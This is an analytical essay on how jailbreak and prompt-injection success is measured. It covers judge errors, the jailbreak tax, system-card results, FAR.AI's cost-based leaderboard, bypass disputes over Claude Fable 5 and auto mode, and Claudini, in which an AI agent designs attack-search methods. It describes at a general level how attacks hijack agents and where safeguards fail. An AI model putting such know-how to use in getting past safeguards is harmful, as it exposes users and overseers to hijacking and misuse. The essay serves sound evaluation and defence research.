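An experiment with eight conditions, 100 goals and 25 attempts at each goal would produce up to 20,000 answers, and someone would have to decide which ones were successful attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, paid five people $2,500 to grade 1,361 chatbot answers. At that price, grading 20,000 answers would cost about $37,000. With an automatic judge, the team could run and score a dozen attacks on 313 forbidden requests for less than a dollar.

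Large jailbreak tests depend on automatic judges, whose mistakes affect the reported success rate. These mistakes often make a system look less safe than it is, which is the opposite of the error that weak attacks cause.

### How a judge decides

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. Other judges ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict, or use a smaller model trained for the task. StrongREJECT gives a language model a marking scheme. The model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

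(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does rambling that contains nothing usable.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with the human grades, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase searching scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and four prompted language models scored them 0.15 to 0.35 too high. OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low. HarmBench's classifier and the two versions of StrongREJECT were within 0.03 of the human average.

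Whether an attack appears to work can depend on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A phrase search put its success rate at 96.0%, while a model using StrongREJECT's marking scheme put it at 2.7%. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. But the marking scheme wasn't always stricter. It gave an attack based on fictional scenes a success rate of 37.3%, while a trained classifier found no successes.

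### From judging errors to a success rate

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. One dataset contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. For the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, Mu's published scores imply these counts:

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
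|---|---|---|---|
| People say success | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| People say failure | 30 | 227 | 257 |
| Total | 85 | 245 | 330 |

The true success rate was 22.1%, while the rate based on the judge's labels was 25.8%. The judge made 30 false positives and 18 false negatives. These 48 errors partly cancelled out, so the judge's count of successes was only 12 too high.

The offset depends on how often attacks really succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reported rate as

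TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the table, TPR is about 75% and FPR about 12%. Suppose the same judge scores 1,000 answers of which only 20 are real successes. It catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 114 of the other 980, so it reports a success rate of 13% instead of 2%. If 800 of the 1,000 were real successes, misses would dominate and it would report 63% instead of 80%.

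*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and false negatives cancel out at only one true attack success rate, FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For this judge that rate is 32%, and below it the judge overstates the attacker's success. A test full of plain refusals would probably have a lower FPR, because refusals are easy to recognise. But even with an FPR of 2%, a true rate of 2% would be reported as 3.5%.

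Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge mistakes one failed attempt in 1,000 for a success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at one request has a 63% chance of being credited with a success even if every attempt fails. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate attacks scored on many attempts from those scored on one, and to account for the judge's false-positive rate. They also recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This would reveal a badly broken judge, but a judge that correctly scores 100 harmless answers could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

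### Accuracy on difficult answers

The best judge in Mu's study, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in one dataset and 95.2% in the other. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed little better than chance.

Its researchers ran five attacks on four downloadable models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People graded 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5 for compliance, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team wanted to know how well judges score answers that differ from the ones their developers validated them on. Answers can differ because an attack garbles a model's writing or because models have different styles. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others. Propaganda, for example, may be subtler than explicit violence.

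The team tested four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the score needed to count as a success didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't either, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

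In Mu's study, the same HarmBench classifier matched human grades on 88.3% of answers in one dataset. The difference probably comes largely from which answers people graded. In *Coin Flip*, people graded only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, because grading thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget.

Both results can be right. A judge that correctly scores 900 plain refusals and labels 100 difficult answers at random, 22 of which are harmful, would be right about 95% of the time. It would also report a success rate of about 5% when the true rate is 2.2%.

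People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%, by the paper's counts. The paper prints the percentage as 78%, but it also says higher grades were progressively rarer, which fits the lower figure. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people rated harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false positives but doesn't add successes that StrongREJECT missed, so it can only lower the rate.

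The team also offers a reduced benchmark of the 41 requests that judges score most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Researchers who adopt it would get more reliable scores, but the harms they test would be those that are easiest to score automatically.

### Errors that differ between systems

A judge that was equally wrong about every system might still rank them correctly. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with StrongREJECT on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so we can't tell from this comparison which judge was more accurate.

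Beyer and colleagues found human labels for a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The automatic judge found that o1 resisted 87.5% of jailbreaks and Claude 78.9%, a statistically significant difference. Under the human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant. The judge made both models look less safe than the human labels did, Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automatic figures from a graph, and note that the original study also had stronger evidence from larger private datasets.

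A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look less safe than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge scores 80% of answers correctly for both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

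Researchers can correct for known error rates by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Evaluators have to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates from answers that people have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 such answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the same error rates to several models without justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one score higher.

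### Does a successful jailbreak give useful help?

Some tests count an answer as a successful attack even when the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from a large jailbreak study. Models in that study had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One prompt asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and considered seven borderline and two harmless.

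Even when the request is harmful, the answer may be useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities as well as its refusals. In further experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to lower the model's performance on ordinary exam questions.

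Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without having to grade dangerous instructions. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, for example by training the models to avoid the subject. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

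The jailbreak tax excludes refusals, so it measures how much accuracy is lost in the answers an attacker actually gets. The PAIR attack cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 94% to roughly 8%. Another attack, which fills the prompt with example conversations, reduced accuracy only slightly. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models did not generally lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

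Newer evidence contradicts the finding about larger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus's accuracy by only about 2%.

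The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest performance losses with attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and reported the best of ten ways of asking each question. Zhu and colleagues' results come from one company's models and from multiple-choice questions, where guessing limits the measured loss. In a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus by 40% on average. Still, they advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model much less useful. A tester who discounts successful attacks on such a model because they expect the jailbreak to weaken it could understate the danger.

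### Which error is larger?

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes an experiment in which the same model's safety was both overstated and understated. When the researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without a jailbreak, none of the three judges found a success. They then made each request 100 times. An informal check by hand found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, so the single attempt had made the model look much safer than it was. The StrongREJECT marking scheme gave a figure of 50%, but the phrase search gave 100%, which made the model look much less safe than it was.

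When a program can check the result objectively, as in many agent tests, scoring adds little error, so weak attacks are likely to be the larger problem. Nasr and colleagues also checked results manually, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the high success rates in their re-tests.

Lenient scoring probably matters more when real successes are rare, attackers make many attempts, and the result is free text that nobody checks by hand. Studies of new jailbreaks often fit this description. Researchers who publish an attack also benefit from a high success rate, whereas the developer of a defence benefits from a low one. I therefore expect papers about attacks to overstate attack success more often than papers about defences. Developers can also make their own systems look less safe by assuming an attacker with more access than outsiders have.

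The two errors could cancel in a particular test, but only by coincidence. Suppose a weak attack succeeds 2% of the time and the best available attack succeeds 13% of the time. With the JailbreakBench judge's error rates calculated above, the measured rate for the weak attack would be about 13%, the same as the best attack's true rate. If someone then discovered an attack that succeeded 60% of the time, the measured rate for the weak attack would still be 13%. Correcting for the judge's errors would lower it to 2%, which is accurate for the weak attack but further from the success rate of the best one.

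## Results from deployed models

AI companies test the models they sell and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a useful case because it reports several kinds of prompt-injection test, with and without added safeguards.

Anthropic writes that its models have "saturated most public benchmarks" for prompt injection, meaning they score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. It has therefore stopped reporting one of these benchmarks, Agent Red Teaming. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues. A leading developer thus accepts the main criticism of easily automated tests, though its replacement tests only partly avoid the problem.

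### Three tests of the same models

Anthropic replaced the retired benchmark with one built by Gray Swan, the company that ran the Arena competition. People wrote the attacks in a public contest against leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,130 that worked on many of those models. These attacks cover 28 scenarios.

Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic tested browser agents with attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. A program checked the outcomes.

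The table gives attack success rates without added safeguards, with the models allowed to reason before acting.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred human attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Shade, coding | Share of attempts | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 7.03% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, browser | Share of attempts | 3.70% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 31.5% |

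Of the four models, Sonnet 5 did worst on the transferred attacks and best on the other two tests. Mythos 5 was more than twice as resistant as Sonnet 5 to the transferred attacks, but the browser attacks hijacked it 32 times as often. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it highlighted the model's record score on a Gray Swan benchmark. A buyer who chose a browser agent by that score could have picked one of the easiest models to hijack, at least without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

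The coding result contributes little to this reversal, because Shade broke eight of the 40 scenarios on Mythos 5 and seven on Sonnet 5. The difference between the models in the browser result is much too large to be chance.

Part of the explanation may be that the tests cover different surfaces (the kinds of software through which an agent acts). Some of the transferred attacks target agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In a separate test of such agents, Shade succeeded in 2.25% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 0.82% on Mythos 5, so a weakness on this surface may have worsened Sonnet 5's result on the mixed benchmark.

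The origin of the attacks may matter more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on later models. A model that shares Opus 4.7's weaknesses will do badly on such a test, and Opus 4.7's direct successor, Opus 4.8, did worst. Sonnet 5 may be much harder to hijack, or it may only have different weaknesses. To find out, testers would have to attack Sonnet 5 itself for as long as they attacked Opus 4.7.

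### One result, several percentages

The three rows also use different units, so their figures are not directly comparable. Opus 5's 0.56% on coding is for one attempt, while its 2.0% on transferred attacks is for 15. Counted by scenario, the coding figure rises to 32.5%, because at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

The formula for repeated attempts cannot convert the success rate per attempt into the share of scenarios broken, because the successes are concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as they were in CAISI's hijacking tasks. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would break about 27 of the 40, twice as many as Shade did.

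Successful attacks were even more concentrated on the other surfaces. In the computer-use test, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, or about 15 times, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. In the browser test, attacks worked in only 11 of 129 scenarios, but in those they worked more than 40% of the time. The average of 3.70% would badly understate the risk to a company whose product resembles one of those 11 scenarios.

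### Zero with the safeguards on

Anthropic repeated the browser test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which look for injected instructions in whatever the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, and this was the most widely reported result. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's claim that the model was nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software.

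The zero success rate is better evidence that auto mode works than that Opus 5 is robust. Without safeguards, the same attacks hijacked Mythos 5 29.7% of the time, but none succeeded with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. These large reductions fit the earlier finding that controls outside the model hold up better than the model's own judgement.

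But the attacks were older than the defence. The red-teamers had developed them on an earlier model, so the zero shows only that auto mode stops these particular attacks. The test does not show what the red-teamers would achieve if they could watch auto mode block an attack and then revise it. Nasr and colleagues found that this kind of revision could raise attack success rates from near zero to above 90%. Auto mode may well do better than the defences they broke, since it checks both what comes in and what goes out.

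Even for attacks like these, 129 scenarios can't show that the rate is zero. If they were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 2.3% (95% confidence). Anthropic selected them by hand, so that limit is only a rough guide.

The result also covers only one surface. For coding, Anthropic reported results with the probes alone, and Shade still broke four of 40 scenarios on Opus 5. On Mythos 5, it broke 11 scenarios with the probes and eight without. Probes should not help an attacker, so the difference is probably noise and gives some idea of how uncertain these counts are.

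### Are the test attackers too strong?

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests use a "deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually can't see the system they are targeting, and every failed attempt increases their risk of being caught. If this is right, the published success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve.

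The argument is sound but limited. Somebody who plants text on a web page doesn't know which agents will read it, which tools those agents have or what their users have asked for. Two hundred attempts on one company's coding agent would also be conspicuous.

The test attackers are also weaker than real ones because Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. In the coding test, Shade had therefore adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. Real attackers can buy access to Opus 5 on the day of its release and practise on it for months. This makes the coding test closer to a static test with very good attacks than to an adaptive one.

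Attackers also don't need to attack the same target repeatedly. Anthropic notes in the same card that one injection on a public web page can compromise every agent that reads it. An attacker who reaches 10,000 agents once each, with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, would expect 50 successes. Detection is also less likely, because each victim sees only one attempt.

In earlier cards, including the one for Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. In a footnote to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that the bounty was still being set up and that results would follow. The fixed and transferred attacks were ready for the release, but the bounty was not. This is a small but direct example of the easier test arriving first, at a company that had already decided to pay for both.

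### The same model in September

Opus 5's results were worse in the September card. Its attack success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. On coding, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27.

The Gray Swan benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Claude Fable 5 also did worse on the larger version, with 6.5% compared with the 2.8% The Decoder had reported in July. Both models' rates more than doubled, so the new attacks or scenarios were probably harder. The 2.0% and 4.8% figures are both correct, but each measures how the model fared against a particular collection of attacks.

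The September benchmark also excluded models that people had attacked in the contests that supplied its attacks. Anthropic explains that such models typically do worse because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Excluding them allows a fair comparison of the remaining models, but it means that every model on the chart faced attacks written for other models. A deployed product loses that advantage once attackers target it.

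In the coding tests, Shade succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on Mythos 5 in July and 9.70% on Fable 5 in September. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The rate was higher in September because Anthropic ran those tests with classifiers that block help with hacking and biology, and when a classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 is the most likely reason. In July, Shade had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7% of attempts with reasoning and 17% without, so frequent fallbacks could produce a figure of this size. A stronger attacker is a less likely cause, because Sonnet 5's main result hardly changed between the two cards. If this is right, a safeguard against users seeking help with hacking made coding agents more vulnerable to hijacking by strangers, and testing for either threat alone would not reveal this.

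On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the fallback made almost no difference. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% of the runs it didn't. Shade had been developed against earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8, whereas the benchmark's attacks came from a contest involving several companies' models. An attack may be more effective when it was developed against the model that ends up answering.

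The new model's results also depend on the test. Fable 5.1 set a record on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, but Shade succeeded against it in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. With the probes on, Shade succeeded in 18.

Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed and corrected the error, which readers could not have done themselves. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the July and September figures are more useful for judging testing methods than for choosing a current model.

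### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has disclosed less about prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers the subject in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better, so the result has to be converted before it can be compared with Anthropic's attack success rates. A high score would mean that the model resists attacks OpenAI already knew about. Anthropic warns against relying on this kind of test, though it is still useful for catching regressions.

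In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Outside tests compare companies more directly. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers had a 20.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Opus 5. In September the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested rival models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Claude without its protections against prompt injection. This should have favoured the rivals, so Claude's lead on this benchmark is probably real.

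Publishing more test results can make a company look worse. VentureBeat reported in a headline that Anthropic's browser agent was hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. The figure, for Opus 4.8, was accurate, but it was available to journalists only because Anthropic had tested the agent without safeguards and published the result. A developer that reports only one score on known attacks avoids such headlines, however secure its product is.

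The detail is useful to customers because it reveals failures that a single score would hide. VentureBeat reports a browser hijacking rate of 5.9% for Mythos Preview. The rate for its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7% in the July card, so resistance to browser attacks appears to have fallen sharply, although Anthropic may have changed the test in between.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

A success rate shows how often attacks work, but a defender may care more about how hard it is to find a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures this difficulty by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. In December 2025 it reported that this time had risen 40-fold for biological misuse, though it had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

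If the institute had reported only whether its experts succeeded, the result would have been 100% throughout and would not have shown the improvement. The time taken also matters in practice, because a longer search deters people with little patience or skill and gives the company more chances to notice the attempt.

However, a fortyfold increase in expert time is hard to interpret without the starting time, since forty times ten minutes is less than seven hours and forty times one week is most of a year. If the experts get better at their work between tests, the measured increase understates how much the safeguards improved. If a company fixes the techniques those experts favour, the increase may overstate the improvement.

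FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. It assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

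| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's choices raised the share of candidates that were universal from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, the two weaker models. The expert used the same building blocks as the random search and did not tailor the candidates to either model. An attacker with the expert's list would usually need only one or two tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, so even $58 may overstate the cost for a skilled person.

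#### What the price adds

Two models can have the same jailbreak success rate but take very different amounts of effort to attack. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on each of them, and 1% of the attempts on each model succeed. On the first model, one jailbreak works on every request and the other 99 never work, so an attacker who finds the one that works can use it for everything. On the second, each jailbreak works on a random 1% of requests, so the attacker has to search again for every new request.

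The price of a jailbreak also includes testing it on many requests to make sure an attacker can rely on it. FAR.AI's model assumes 103 requests. A sensible attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed.

Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in ten passes this quick check and one in 50 is universal. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, and 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts before finding a universal jailbreak. At ten cents an attempt, that costs about $88. Testing all 50 candidates fully would cost $515. FAR.AI also raises the estimate when the successful candidates are near-copies, because an attacker is more likely to miss ten versions of one trick than ten separate tricks.

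These choices greatly affect the result. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. The detailed cost model in the full report gives $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the quick check. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices. FAR.AI cautions that the figures assume an attacker who already has its software, and they don't include anybody's time.

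The launch post also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The full report contradicts this, because it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

#### What "over $14,000" means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random combinations, so the true share among all such combinations is probably below about 0.3%. Its figure for the two models is the cost of searching at that rate. This is a minimum for someone who draws random combinations from this pool. It doesn't apply to someone who invents a new technique, and it can't be used to tell which of the two models is stronger.

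FAR.AI left out what it calls dynamic attacks, which adjust to the target's responses. It says that running them on so many candidates and requests would cost too much, so cost directly decided which threat was measured. It also says these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models that came out best. FAR.AI acknowledges this limitation, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and treating a failure as much more informative than a pass.

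Automatic scoring may also have missed some successful attacks. FAR.AI compared its automatic judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology it missed 33%. A biology jailbreak that worked on every request would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. If the judge's errors were independent, such a jailbreak would reach that threshold less than one time in ten.

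This could partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, but not fully, because ten expert candidates did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The 33% also comes from only 60 answers, and the judge may miss fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed jailbreaks but believes this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for the large gap between the top and bottom pairs, but the possibility of missed jailbreaks makes the zeros in biology weaker evidence of safety.

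### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. i-SCOOP, a technology site, reported that an external bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming groups had not found one for long agentic tasks either, although the UK institute had made early progress towards one in a brief initial test. Within days of the release, people claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards.

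Both sides can be right, because they counted different things. The bounty's result concerns universal jailbreaks, whereas a claimed bypass needs only one answer that the model should have refused. A model with no universal jailbreak could still answer a thousand harmful requests, each in response to a different trick.

*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and simple disguises almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, or roughly 900, which could be considered a serious weakness even though the attack failed on most requests.

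Fable 5's design makes individual bypass claims harder to check. When its classifiers flag a question about biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. A screenshot of a worrying answer may therefore show a weakness in Opus 4.8, or an answer that the company permits, rather than a failure of Fable 5's safeguards.

If testers in the bounty found universal jailbreaks at a steady random rate, 1,000 hours without one would suggest that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average (95% confidence). That would be a considerable obstacle for an amateur. But the estimate is rough, because bounty hunters differ in skill and many try the same ideas. The UK institute's early progress suggests that specialists need less time than the bounty results imply.

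FAR.AI's test in July supports Anthropic's narrower claim, since none of its 1,500 candidates was universal on Fable 5. It doesn't settle the claims about bypasses, because a technique that worked on half of the requests in every domain would also have counted as a failure. An independent tester could resolve the dispute by running each claimed bypass on a fixed set of harmful requests, then publishing how often it succeeded and how useful the answers were.

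Anthropic worded its claim for the next model differently, writing in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Grading jailbreaks by severity makes sense because a vague answer about chemistry is less dangerous than a working recipe. It also lets a company acknowledge many lesser jailbreaks without contradicting its headline claim, so readers need to know what counts as "critical".

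### Claude Code's auto mode

Published attack success rates for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seem impossible to reconcile. A commissioned test of its auto mode found a rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported rates of 60 to 80% on a small sample.

The commissioned result is reported to two decimal places but is less precise than that. If each scenario counts once, one success in the 72 scenarios would have given a rate of 1.39%, so the result could not have fallen between zero and 1.39%. Even with no successes, the true rate for scenarios of that kind could still be about 4%.

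Rehberger's sample is too small to estimate how often attacks on auto mode succeed in general, but it is enough to show that a working attack exists. Even if that attack had succeeded in only three of five tries, a true success rate below about 15% would be unlikely. Attacks on the same product can easily succeed 0% of the time in a test of 72 chosen scenarios and 70% of the time for an outsider free to choose any attack, because the first figure is an average over attacks that somebody had prepared and the second is the success rate of one that works.

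The difference matters more now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code, as Anthropic notes in its September card. VentureBeat reports that researchers at PromptArmor found a way to steal confidential files through Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, within days of its release. Anthropic later used Cowork for the browser test that ended in zero, so that result may partly reflect repairs made since then.

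Outside tests do not always break the system, and in one public challenge all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of the attacks the system would face, the chance of success per attempt would be below about 0.05%. At Shade's 0.56% success rate against Opus 5 on coding, 6,000 attempts would have produced more than 30 successes.

The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers, who are probably the majority, will usually fail against that set-up. It is weak evidence about specialists, because open challenges attract many people who try one or two familiar ideas, so 6,000 attempts may contain only a few dozen different attacks. It also doesn't outweigh Rehberger's result, because a single attack that works reliably is enough to harm users.

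## Whether automating stronger attackers removes the problem

If testers leave out skilled attackers because of their cost, AI agents might solve the problem by doing the attackers' work. An agent could study a defence, design an attack for it and revise the attack overnight for little more than the price of the computing. Testers could then measure threats they now skip, and published figures would come closer to the worst case. Research from 2026 supports much of this, but automating attacks doesn't reduce the cost of every part of a test.

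### Claudini

*AutoRed* and similar programs write attack prompts. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent instead writes programs that search for them. The agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, starts with 33 published search methods similar to GCG, their results, and a script that scores new methods on a fixed computing budget. In each round, it reads the earlier results, writes and runs a new method, and uses the score to plan the next one. The loop can run without a human, although the researchers could step in.

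The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best older method got 19 of the 40 past the filter (47.5%), while the best agent-written method got 32 (80%). A second, independent run reached 75%. The researchers picked each run's best method by its score on those same 40 requests, which probably makes the 80% slightly too high, but they picked the best older method the same way.

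In another experiment, the agent practised making three small models produce random token sequences, a task unrelated to safety. The attack methods it developed also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which Nasr and colleagues had broken by other means. The agent's methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning. The attacker only had to make the model print the word "Hacked", which is easier than making an agent steal a file.

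The researchers propose that attacks designed by research agents should become the minimum test for a defence, and argue that robustness claims are not credible if the defence fails it. This is a reasonable demand because the price is low. Each run used five A100 graphics processors and an AI subscription costing at most $200. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, an experiment took about 19 minutes, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours, or 160 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the processors would cost about $320.

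However, all the attacks need white-box access, so outside testers can normally run them only on downloadable models. The attacks also work on tokens directly, and some of the resulting text may split into different tokens when a person types it into a chat window, which can make an attack that worked in the laboratory fail.

The agents mostly recombined parts of published methods and tuned their settings. New ideas were rare, and most concerned how to continue when a search gets stuck. Agents also did much worse without the library of 33 methods. On the random-token task, where a lower loss is better, Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. This suggests the agents would struggle more with a kind of defence that nobody has attacked before. The paper also cites AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 test in which the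 best agents broke 75% of exercise-style image defences but only 21% of real ones. The Claudini researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and newer models may already do better.

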